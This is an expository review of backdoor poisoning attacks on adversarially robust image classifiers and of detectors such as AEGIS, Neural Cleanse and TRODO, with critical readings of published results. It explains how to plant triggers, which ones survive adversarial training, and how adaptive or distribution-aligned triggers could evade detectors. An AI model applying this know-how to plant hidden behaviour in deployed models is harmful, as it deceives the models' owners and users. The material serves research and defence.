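# Blind, hidden-trigger and adaptive backdoor attacks on adversarially robust models

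## Backdoors, adversarial training and what happens when they meet

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker, a faint pattern, an ordinary object or a word. The model works as its owner expects on every other input, so tests on ordinary data don't reveal the backdoor. Models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly at test time, without interfering with training, so that the model gets them wrong. The main defence against these is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on the worst small changes they can find to each input. Researchers call the resulting model robust, but the term covers only small changes to inputs, not tampering with training.

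### The basic patch attack

Much later work builds on a demonstration in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Suppose an attacker wants the model to read a 3 as a 7. He copies some of the 3s in the training set, turns on one bright pixel in the bottom right-hand corner of each copy, labels the copies "7" and adds them to the set. This is called poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The bright pixel is the trigger and 7 is the target class. Training then proceeds much as usual, and the network learns both to read digits and to label a 3 with a lit corner as a 7.

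With a larger patch the recipe is the same. If $x$ is the clean image, $p$ the patch and $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch simply replaces whatever lay underneath it.

Gu and colleagues tested backdoors for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. On triggered images, they gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. Poisoning 10% of the training data was enough. The trigger was in a corner that is always dark in genuine MNIST images, so nobody would set off the backdoor by accident. The same method worked on street signs, where a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made a network classify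 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Two numbers describe the outcome of such an attack. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, they are

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x)=y\big], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}\big].$$

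Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $y$ is the true label and $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. The attacker wants both to be high, since nobody would deploy a model with poor clean accuracy.

The 3s marked "7" are dirty-label poison: their labels are false, and a person who looked through the data could find them. *TED-LaST* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, describes this as the most common approach. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. The data then contain 7s with a bright corner pixel, correctly labelled "7", so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. But the model learns the trigger less well, because the shape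 of the digit is already enough to predict the label. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a plain 3-by-3-pixel clean-label trigger on 5% of the MNIST training images, and it fooled an ordinarily trained network only 17.2% of the time. Most clean-label attacks therefore use a second model to make the trigger easier to learn.

Attackers also differ in their level of access. Some can only post poisoned images online for others to collect. In the BadNets scenario, the attacker runs the whole training process for the victim or publishes a trained model for others to download.

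### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is on an example $x$ with label $y$ drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Nothing in this formula constrains the model just beside an example, and that is where adversarial examples lie. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each example with the worst loss in its neighbourhood:

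$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the model should learn to resist. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the model so that the attack fails. If the worst loss is small, every change in $\mathcal{S}$ fails, including ones no one has thought of yet. The formula gives no guarantee for changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

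The usual perturbation set is a pixel budget, which limits how much each pixel value can change. Digital images store the brightness of each colour in each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all of these numbers at once, each by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from a standard ten-class collection) has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so the attacker can change 3,072 numbers, each by an amount that people hardly notice. In symbols, the condition is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in absolute value.

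No one can try every combination of nudges, so Mądry and colleagues search for a bad one with projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The search moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls any pixel that has left the budget back inside, and the process repeats. For CIFAR-10, the search started from a random point inside the budget of 8 and took seven steps of size 2 each time a training image came up. The network trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, it classified 45.8% correctly. These 2017 scores are of historical interest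 only, but adversarial training still means this procedure or a variant of it.

Besides changes within a pixel budget, developers can train against small spatial distortions, which move pixels instead of changing their brightness, or against changes that a model of human vision rates as slight. They have to choose before training starts, usually without knowing what trigger, if any, is in the data.

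### Where the two meet

An adversarial example is crafted for one input, whereas a trigger works on any input that carries it, because the model learned to respond to it during training. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were fixed, because neural networks are meant to pick out particular properties of an input and treat them specially. On that view, a backdoored model has learned correctly from corrupt data. A search for adversarial examples also doesn't settle whether a model has a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which ran standard adversarial attacks against backdoored image classifiers, concludes that finding no adversarial examples aimed at the attacker's class is no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

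Backdoors and adversarial training interact because adversarial training uses whatever labels it receives. For example, suppose a model is adversarially trained with a pixel budget $\epsilon$ on a picture $x$ of a 3, labelled "3", and its poisoned copy $\tilde{x}$, labelled "7".

If the trigger is so faint that $\tilde{x}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the clean and poisoned examples conflict. Training on the clean one penalises any answer but 3 throughout its neighbourhood, which includes $\tilde{x}$, while training on the poisoned one penalises any answer but 7 at $\tilde{x}$. No model can satisfy both, so either the model fits the clean examples and the backdoor fails, or the training loss stays suspiciously high. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a version of this for two-class problems with mislabelled poison. Given enough data, the learner will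 with high probability either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupt. In a small trial on MNIST, the worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned images. However, the theorem makes the demanding assumption that the learner knows a perturbation set containing the trigger and can minimise the worst-case loss over it.

A bold patch escapes the contradiction. The budget that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a bright pixel in a dark corner moves much further than that. The neighbourhoods of $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ then have no point in common, and the poisoned copy adds its own term to the objective:

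$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\tilde{x}+\delta,\,7).$$

Making this term small requires the model to predict 7 for the patched image and for every image near it. Adversarial training therefore makes the backdoor robust too, and adding a little noise to the patched image no longer changes the false prediction.

Clean-label poison has no false labels to protect, and at first sight it falls under a reassuring result. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied attackers who spoil a model's accuracy by slightly altering correctly labelled training images. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the original data and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ the altered version, with every label intact and every input moved by at most $\epsilon$. Then for any classifier $f$

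$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on the original data, and the right side is the worst-case loss on the altered data, which adversarial training minimises. The inequality holds because each original image lies within $\epsilon$ of its altered copy, so a model that is correct throughout the copy's neighbourhood is also correct on the original.

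Dirty-label poison violates the theorem's condition on labels, and a bold patch violates its condition on size. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem bounds the loss on *untriggered* data, where a backdoored model does well anyway, so the guarantee can hold for a model with a working backdoor. To classify a triggered test image correctly, the model has to give the right answer throughout the neighbourhood of the clean test image, and the triggered image has to lie inside that neighbourhood.

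Experiments confirm that the effect of adversarial training on a backdoor depends heavily on how well the perturbation set matches the trigger. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10 with a small checkerboard patch. The attack still succeeded every time after training with a pixel budget of 12/255, but training against slight spatial distortions cut its success to about 3%. The results reversed when the trigger was a cartoon image blended faintly over the whole picture. A pixel budget of only 4/255 then cut success from 98% to under 5%, while spatial training did little. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training helps on balance, since Weng and colleagues found that it made their clean-label triggers more effective.

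### Hidden, invisible and distribution-aligned triggers

Two pairs of ideas run together in this literature, and the confusion matters for what an experiment can show.

A hidden trigger, as Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash use the term in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), never appears in the training data. The attacker first shows it at test time. It can be plainly visible, and theirs was a coloured square covering just under 2% of the image. The poisoned training pictures look like ordinary members of the target class and have correct labels, but the attacker has adjusted them so that, inside the network, they resemble pictures with the square on them. An invisible trigger is one too faint for people to notice, such as a slight warping of the whole image, and may well be present in every poisoned example. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), a later hidden-trigger attack on image classifiers,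 distinguishes the two categories, but some other papers do not. *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) describes two of its triggers as "hidden" in some places and "invisible" in others. These were faint patterns added to 30% of the training images, so success against them is evidence about invisible triggers. It does not show what happens when the trigger is absent from the training data.

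"Distribution-aligned" also has two meanings. The same researchers built a detector, AEGIS, on the premise that poisoned images in the target class form a separate distribution from the clean ones. An attacker can undermine this premise by choosing a trigger that makes the input look like ordinary data. The standard example is a pair of glasses in a face photograph, and Abbasi and colleagues call such triggers semantic. The attacker can also target the feature representation, which is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input in a late layer, just before the output. In this case, the attacker tries to make the representations of triggered inputs fall among those of the target class's clean examples, whatever the inputs look like to a person.

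Neither kind of alignment guarantees the other. A network could learn to classify every face with glasses as one person but still represent those faces as a separate cluster, which a detector that counts clusters might find. An attacker who controls training could also push the representations of images with a conspicuous patch into the middle of the target class, so that the cluster count looks normal even though anyone would notice the patch. Soremekun and colleagues raise both possibilities when discussing what might defeat AEGIS, but they test neither.

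The question is which of these attacks still work against a robust model. It covers hidden and distribution-aligned triggers, as well as blind backdoors, which an attacker plants by altering the training code without seeing the data or the finished model, and adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Soremekun and colleagues called blind and adaptive attacks on robust models open problems, and it remains to establish how far later experiments and proofs have solved them.

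## Backdoors and a detector tested on robust image classifiers

Soremekun and colleagues planted backdoors in robust image classifiers and built a detector, AEGIS, to find them. In their scenario, a customer who can't train a robust model himself gives his data to a contractor, who adds poisoned images before training. The customer can inspect the finished model's inner workings and still has his own clean data, but he never sees the poisoned images.

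### Twelve backdoored models

The researchers trained twelve backdoored robust models, one for each combination of three datasets and four triggers. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes and shoes. For comparison, they trained a robust model without a backdoor on each dataset, as well as ordinary models with and without backdoors. Every poisoned image was labelled with the target class, class 7, which is the digit 7 in MNIST, the horse in CIFAR-10 and the sneaker in Fashion-MNIST.

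Two of the triggers were visible: a small square in the bottom right-hand corner, and a pair of smaller squares in opposite corners. Each covered less than 1% of the image, and Soremekun and colleagues added it to 1% of the training images. They added the other two triggers, which were invisible, to 30% of the training images. Both invisible triggers come from *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), and Soremekun and colleagues used the faintest version of each. The static trigger is a faint grid that brightens one pixel in every block of the image by the same small amount. The adversarial trigger is a single faint pattern that the attacker calculates with an existing model to push images of one class towards the target class.

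For adversarial training, they used an L2 budget of 0.5, which limits the overall length of a change instead of limiting each pixel separately:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\;\le\;0.5.$$

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. An attacker can use the whole budget on one pixel or spread it over the image. If the attacker spreads it evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number can change by just over 2 brightness levels out of 255.

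The average attack success rate was 67.83% on the robust models and 75.86% on the ordinary ones. Soremekun and colleagues conclude that robust models are highly susceptible to backdoors, though less so than ordinary models, and that this difference holds for every type of attack. The individual results, in per cent, are less tidy:

| Trigger | MNIST, robust / ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, robust / ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust / ordinary |
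|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 99.96 / 99.97 | 96.26 / 97.50 | 82.58 / 99.14 |
| Two squares | 100.00 / 99.96 | 99.77 / 99.81 | 99.85 / 99.97 |
| Static invisible | 37.53 / 38.59 | 33.33 / 43.47 | 21.08 / 99.02 |
| Adversarial invisible | 59.87 / 25.30 | 61.00 / 54.56 | 22.72 / 53.02 |

The static invisible trigger on CIFAR-10 accounts for about four fifths of the net gap between the two averages. Without that pair of models, the averages are close, at 72.1% and 73.8%. The results for the adversarial invisible trigger also contradict the claim about every type of attack. This trigger worked better on the robust models for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and its average over the three datasets was 47.86% on robust models and 44.29% on ordinary ones.

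The low success rates also overstate the backdoor's effect, because the researchers put the trigger on all test images, including those that already belonged to the target class, which make up about a tenth of each test set. A model that ignored the trigger would therefore score around 10%. If the robust CIFAR-10 model recognised all the horses, a rate of 21.08% means it classified about one in eight of the other images as horses. Some of those were probably ordinary mistakes, since this model also misclassified 18% of clean images.

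The three datasets are not equally good tests of adversarial training. When the researchers attacked their clean models with adversarial examples under the same budget of 0.5, the ordinary MNIST model still classified 99.13% of images correctly, against 99.55% for the robust one. The budget was so small for MNIST that adversarial training made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model classified 0.01% correctly under attack and the robust one 68.64%. A difference in backdoor success is therefore most informative on CIFAR-10, where the average fell from 87.8% on ordinary models to 56.6% on robust ones. Only the pair of squares worked as well on robust models as on ordinary ones.

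This is roughly what one would expect from the geometry of the perturbation set. A white square of nine pixels in a black corner of a colour image has an L2 length of about 5, ten times the budget, so adversarial training doesn't create a conflict between the clean and poisoned images. One example in Liao and colleagues is a faint grid that raises a pixel in every block by 6 levels out of 255. With blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, its length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.65. The neighbourhoods of a clean image and its poisoned copy then overlap, and training assigns two different labels in the overlap. The explanation fits MNIST less well. The same grid would be even shorter on those smaller grey images, yet it worked about equally badly on the robust and ordinary models.

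The invisible triggers also lowered accuracy on clean images. The robust CIFAR-10 models that contained them classified 80% to 82% of these images correctly, compared with 90.28% for the robust model without a backdoor, a drop that a careful customer might notice. With the visible triggers, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the clean model's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bold patch survives adversarial training. Its evidence on invisible triggers is weak and mixed, and comes from a single model for each combination.

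### How AEGIS looks for a backdoor

AEGIS depends on a side effect of adversarial training. Anyone with access to a classifier can alter an image's pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, such as "sneaker". With an ordinary model, the result usually looks like the original picture plus a little noise, because tiny changes are enough to raise the score. Adversarial training makes tiny changes ineffective, so raising the score requires adding larger features that the model associates with sneakers, and the picture begins to look like a sneaker.

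Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate realistic pictures without any dedicated image generator. Starting from a seed image $x_0$, they solved

$$x=\underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(x',y),$$

that is, they looked within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the seed for the image that the model most readily assigns to class $y$. The method produced recognisable pictures from a thousand classes of photographs, even though the classifier behind it was only 45% accurate.

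If a robust model's idea of a class can be drawn out in this way, a trigger that the model has learned to associate with the class should come out too. AEGIS checks every class in four steps:

1. It takes 500 random training images from any class and alters each of them to raise the score of the class under examination. The limit $\varepsilon$ is 100 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can't be more than about 55 apart, so in practice the search is free to go anywhere.
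2. It computes the feature representations of the generated images and of clean training images from the class.
3. It reduces these long lists of numbers to points on a map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points next to each other.
4. It counts the clusters on the map with mean shift, an algorithm that moves candidate centres towards the places where points are densest and merges those that end up together. It flags the class if there are more than two clusters.

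The threshold is two because even a harmless class produces two clusters. The generated images exaggerate the features of the class, so they cluster separately from the real ones. In a target class, the generated images also separate from each other. For the poisoned sneaker class, some generated images looked like shoes, while others showed the small square in the corner. The customer can look at the images in each cluster and judge what the model has learned.

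### What AEGIS found and missed

AEGIS flagged eleven of the twelve backdoored robust models and none of the three clean ones. With visible triggers, the target class always produced three or four clusters and every other class exactly two. With invisible triggers, AEGIS missed the static trigger on MNIST and flagged the MNIST model with the adversarial trigger for the wrong reason. The digit 3, which was unrelated to the attack, produced three clusters, while the target digit, 7, produced only two. AEGIS therefore identified the right class in ten models. It also flagged 6 of the 54 harmless classes in the models with invisible triggers, the 11.1% false positive rate that Soremekun and colleagues report.

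Their other claim, that AEGIS never flags a clean model as backdoored, is based on tests of three clean models. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still classify all three correctly one time in eight.

The researchers ran AEGIS five times on each of the six models with visible triggers, the easy cases, and it found the backdoor in 27 of the 30 runs. A run takes five to nine minutes, so they recommend doing several. When they varied the limit $\varepsilon$, AEGIS missed the backdoor in one of 54 trials, on MNIST at a limit of 60. They attribute this to the limit being too low. But two MNIST images can't be more than 28 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 60 should work as well as 100, and chance is a likelier explanation.

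The choice of algorithms matters more. When the researchers replaced t-SNE with principal component analysis, a simpler way to reduce the dimensions, AEGIS found two clusters in every class of two backdoored CIFAR-10 models and missed both backdoors. They also tried two other clustering algorithms in place of mean shift. Affinity propagation produced a useless count of 17 to 196 clusters per class, while HDBSCAN worked nearly as well as mean shift. Whether the third cluster appears therefore depends on the method. AEGIS finds it on a t-SNE map, and t-SNE is known to preserve neighbourhoods better than distances.

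AEGIS doesn't work on ordinary models. In a trial on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with the single-square trigger, it found two clusters in every class, including the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, names the restriction to robust models as the method's main limitation. AEGIS has this limitation because its first step, raising a class score, doesn't reliably produce recognizable images on an ordinary model.

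### Neural Cleanse and later detectors

Other detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Soremekun and colleagues chose for comparison, searches for the smallest fixed change that makes a model assign most images to a given class, and does this for each class. A planted trigger is a shortcut to the target class, so the change needed to reach that class should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual each change is with an anomaly index and flags any class with an index above 2.

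The researchers tested the detector on two CIFAR-10 models with the single-square trigger. It identified the target class in the ordinary model but not in the robust one, where that class had an index of only 0.68 at the default settings. They then varied two settings over seven values each, and no class had an index above 2 in any of the 14 trials.

The researchers' explanation is that a robust model resists the kind of small change that Neural Cleanse looks for. This explanation is incomplete, because the corner square is also a small change, measured by the number of pixels, and it sent 82.58% of test images to the target class. The search method may be partly responsible. The researchers altered 100 images with projected gradient descent and averaged the size of the changes. There is no particular reason to expect a search that alters images individually to find the one fixed pattern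 that works on all of them.

Neural Cleanse also has trouble with ordinary models. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports that Neural Cleanse almost always fails on deeper networks, either passing backdoored models as clean or flagging clean ones as backdoored. Depth alone doesn't explain the failure in the AEGIS study, because the ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 models in that study had the same architecture. Still, a result from one robust model is weak evidence that adversarial training defeats Neural Cleanse.

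Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*. For each of five datasets, they assembled 160 clean models and 160 backdoored ones, 20 for each of eight attacks. The attacks included slight image warping, triggers that differ from one image to the next, and a clean-label method. The researchers tested detectors on both ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of the models. Half of the models were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

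On attacks with a single target class, Neural Cleanse scored 55.0% on the ordinary models and 49.4% on the adversarially trained ones, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The effect of adversarial training is clearer with stronger detectors. MM-BD, designed for any type of trigger, fell from 79.3% to 62.1%, and UMD, designed for attacks with several target classes, fell from 75.4% to 58.0%.

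Mirzaei and colleagues' own detector, TRODO, fell only from 90.7% to 87.3%. It takes images that belong to none of the model's classes, such as heavily distorted photographs, and changes them slightly to raise the model's confidence in some class. Confidence rises more in a backdoored model than in a clean one, because poisoning leaves regions where the model's confidence is unwarranted. Adversarial training protects the model near its training images but not in these distant regions, so the difference remains.

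Mirzaei and colleagues also trained backdoored models specifically to mislead TRODO. The most damaging attack, which gives every class its own target, reduced TRODO's detection accuracy on adversarially trained models from 86.0% to 74.1%. This study is one of the few to combine adversarial training, a backdoor and an attacker who knows the defence. However, its detection figures don't measure how often the triggers worked on the robust models. They also don't cover AEGIS, which the researchers left out of the comparison and which appears not to have been independently replicated.

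### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Images generated from a robust classifier can reveal enough to let a stranger use the backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, began with ordinary poisoned classifiers and made them robust after training. Their method, denoised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times, cleans each noisy copy with a separate network $D$, and takes the most common answer of the original classifier $f$:

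$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(D(x+\delta))=c\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

One of their classifiers distinguished pandas from airplanes and had a backdoor that made it answer "airplane". When the researchers altered panda pictures until the smoothed classifier got them wrong, patches of strong colour appeared, mostly matching the trigger's colours. Such patches were much rarer with a clean classifier. A person could then use a colour or a fragment from the altered pictures as a new trigger. These new triggers worked about as well as the original, and sometimes better, although their maker had seen neither the original trigger nor the training data. The same procedure didn't break clean classifiers.

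The method is limited to patches and relies on human judgement about which regions look suspicious. It also does not show whether a backdoor survives adversarial training, because smoothing wraps the poisoned network without changing it. However, it suggests that a defender could get around AEGIS's main limitation by smoothing an ordinary model first and then examining the images it generates.

The 2026 paper *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* looks for alternative triggers in the feature representation instead of in pictures. Let $\mu^{\text{clean}}$ be the average representation of clean images and $\mu^{\text{trig}}$ that of the same images with the trigger. The backdoor direction is

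$$d=\frac{\mu^{\text{trig}}-\mu^{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu^{\text{trig}}-\mu^{\text{clean}}\|_2}.$$

The researchers then searched for small changes to an image that both produce the target class and move the image's representation along $d$. They tried this on CIFAR-10 models they had repaired with BAN, a defence that fine-tunes a model to suppress backdoors. The original trigger succeeded only 8% to 21% of the time on the repaired models, close to chance, but the new changes succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. This suggests that a defence can disable a trigger while leaving much of the backdoor in place.

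All the models were ordinary ones, which weakens the evidence, because a change calculated for an individual image can easily make an ordinary model predict almost any class. Some of the 74% to 87% may therefore be plain adversarial examples. The main experiments do not report how often the same search succeeds on clean models, which would help to separate adversarial examples from backdoor effects. A robust model would make a better test, because a small change within its training budget rarely produces a chosen class unless something like a backdoor helps.

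The paper's theoretical argument doesn't automatically carry over to robust models either. It assumes that a model's answers, with and without the trigger, stay the same under *most* small random changes. Adversarial training aims to keep answers the same under *every* small change, and the paper notes that requiring this both with and without the trigger would be contradictory when the trigger is faint.

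### What the AEGIS study left open

AEGIS counts clusters, so it can find a backdoor only if the poisoned images add a cluster. For that to happen, the robust model must produce triggered images when AEGIS raises the target class's score, and it must represent them separately from the other generated images. If the target class is sneaker, a picture of a cat with a square in the corner meets both conditions easily because it has nothing in common with a sneaker. With a distribution-aligned trigger, such as glasses on a face, the triggered images may fall into the same cluster as the other generated images, leaving the count at two.

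A class could also form several clusters without any attack. Soremekun and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts pictures into "dog" and "not dog", where the second class contains cats, horses and rats. They say a customer with the clean training data can check how many clusters to expect. This helps avoid false alarms but doesn't help detect a trigger that adds no cluster.

Soremekun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might craft triggers to match the distribution of the training data. They also call the success and mitigation of three kinds of attack on robust models open research problems: blind backdoors, adaptive attacks, and trojaning, in which the attacker designs the trigger or the malicious behaviour around the network's own neurons. They say nobody had investigated these attacks on robust models, and they leave them for future work. The study appeared in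 the journal *Computers and Security* in April 2023, about three years after its first version.

Hidden triggers, which never appear in the training data, aren't on that list, but the experiments didn't cover them either. Soremekun and colleagues use the word "hidden" for the two invisible triggers they tested.

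## Whether adversarial training makes backdoors easier or harder to plant

In the AEGIS experiments, backdoors were on average slightly less successful on robust models than on ordinary ones. In the same year, Weng and colleagues reported that making a model more resistant to adversarial examples also makes it more vulnerable to backdoors. Gao and colleagues later found that adversarial training could nearly eliminate backdoors. Most of the conflict comes from the different triggers, labels and perturbation sets the researchers used.

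### Weak triggers that became strong

Weng and colleagues used clean labels but didn't strengthen the trigger with a second model, because the changes such a model produces resemble adversarial perturbations and could have interfered with adversarial training. They put a plain patch in the bottom right-hand corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. ImageNet has a thousand classes, each with only about 0.1% of the images, so the 5% can't be a share of the whole dataset there. The pixel budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two.

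Adversarial training did its usual job. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under adversarial attack went from 0% to 48.9%. But the patch's success rate rose too, from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. The researchers then tried triggers that are harder to notice, or put the patch on fewer images, and success rose in every case. The table gives it in per cent:

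| Trigger | MNIST, ordinary / adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ordinary / adversarial training | ImageNet, ordinary / adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on 5% of images | 17.2 / 67.2 | 64.1 / 99.9 | 3.9 / 65.4 |
| Patch on 1% of images | 8.4 / 52.6 | 15.2 / 88.9 | 0.6 / 20.8 |
| Smallest patch (one pixel; 7 by 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2 / 57 | 31.1 / 69.8 | 3.7 / 18.2 |
| Patch in a random corner | 4.6 / 59.9 | 31.4 / 95.1 | 3.4 / 63.5 |
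| Watermark | 17.7 / 84.9 | 84.2 / 90.9 | 13.4 / 46.8 |
| Small region with the blue removed | not applicable | 33.5 / 72.4 | 1.1 / 16.4 |

Certified training also made backdoors easier to plant. Weng and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron could reach if the input changed anywhere within the budget. Training pushes the correct class ahead even in the worst case. For many images, the bounds then prove that no change within the budget alters the answer. On MNIST, certified training raised the backdoor's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor already succeeded 99.9% of the time with ordinary training on the network used for this experiment, so the researchers cut the poison to 0.5% of the images. Certified training then raised the success rate from 81.8% to 100%, although the certified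 network classified only 50.8% of clean images correctly.

Their explanation is that a trigger is a robust feature. Adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that a small change can destroy, but a patch survives small changes. The attacker has also made the patch a reliable sign of the target class, so the network learns it. In their saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences a prediction, the robust network relied more on shapes that people can recognise.

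There is probably a second reason, specific to the clean-label setting. An ordinary network can predict the label from the rest of the image, so it hardly needs the patch. Adversarial training removes many of the other clues, which makes the images harder to classify and the patch more useful. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 79.3%.

The missing blue is also a robust trigger by the measure that adversarial training uses, because removing the blue from a bright pixel can change its value by up to 255 levels, and the training budget was 8. Weng and colleagues treat this trigger as an exception because people would hardly call it a robust feature, but human perception isn't the relevant standard.

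### Finding and unlearning the poison

Weng and colleagues also tested two methods for removing poisoned images before the final training run. Both look for images in the target class that produce unusual activations inside a network. Spectral signatures removes the images furthest from the class average, while activation clustering splits the class into two groups and removes the suspicious one. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, switching from standard to adversarial training reduced the share of removed images that were actually poisoned from 81.6% to 50.1% for spectral signatures and from 100% to 48.2% for activation clustering.

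This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the higher figures come from dirty-label poison and ordinary training and the lower ones from clean-label poison and adversarial training. The lower figures can still be compared with random removal. The target class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so clean-label poison in 5% of the whole set affects half of that class, and removing images from the class at random would score 50%. With 1% poisoned, random removal would score 10%, and the two methods scored about the same, at 10.6% and 9.59%.

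Unlearning worked better. In this procedure, Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and then fine-tunes the model on images that carry it but don't all have the target label, so the model learns that the trigger doesn't predict the label. Unlearning failed to remove a complex watermark backdoor from an ordinary CIFAR-10 model trained on dirty-label poison, where the attack still succeeded 39.3% of the time. On the robust model with clean-label poison, success fell from 92.7% to 1.2%. The two models again differed in both poison labels and training method, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

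In the AEGIS study, by contrast, Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class of a robust model. The two results are compatible because Neural Cleanse flags a class only if the trigger it reconstructs is unusually small, whereas removing the backdoor only requires a reconstruction close enough to the real trigger.

### Changing the perturbation set

Gao and colleagues asked whether the trade-off would hold for other perturbation budgets and types. They put a 3-by-3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, again with correct labels. Up to a pixel budget of 12/255, larger budgets made the attack more successful, as Weng and colleagues' results would suggest. At 12/255, the attack always worked and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, success fell close to zero, but clean accuracy also dropped to about 70%.

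The spatial training that cut the checkerboard's success to 3.03% did less harm to clean accuracy, which was 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels slightly breaks up a checkerboard, so the network can't rely on it. The faint cartoon blended over the whole picture survives such distortions much better and still worked about 80% of the time.

The worst-case search matters, since random changes weakened the backdoors much less. When the researchers randomly distorted the training images enough to lower clean accuracy to a similar 83.68%, the checkerboard trigger still succeeded 44.98% of the time. With random noise, the blended trigger succeeded 56.86% of the time, compared with 4.56% under adversarial training at similar accuracy.

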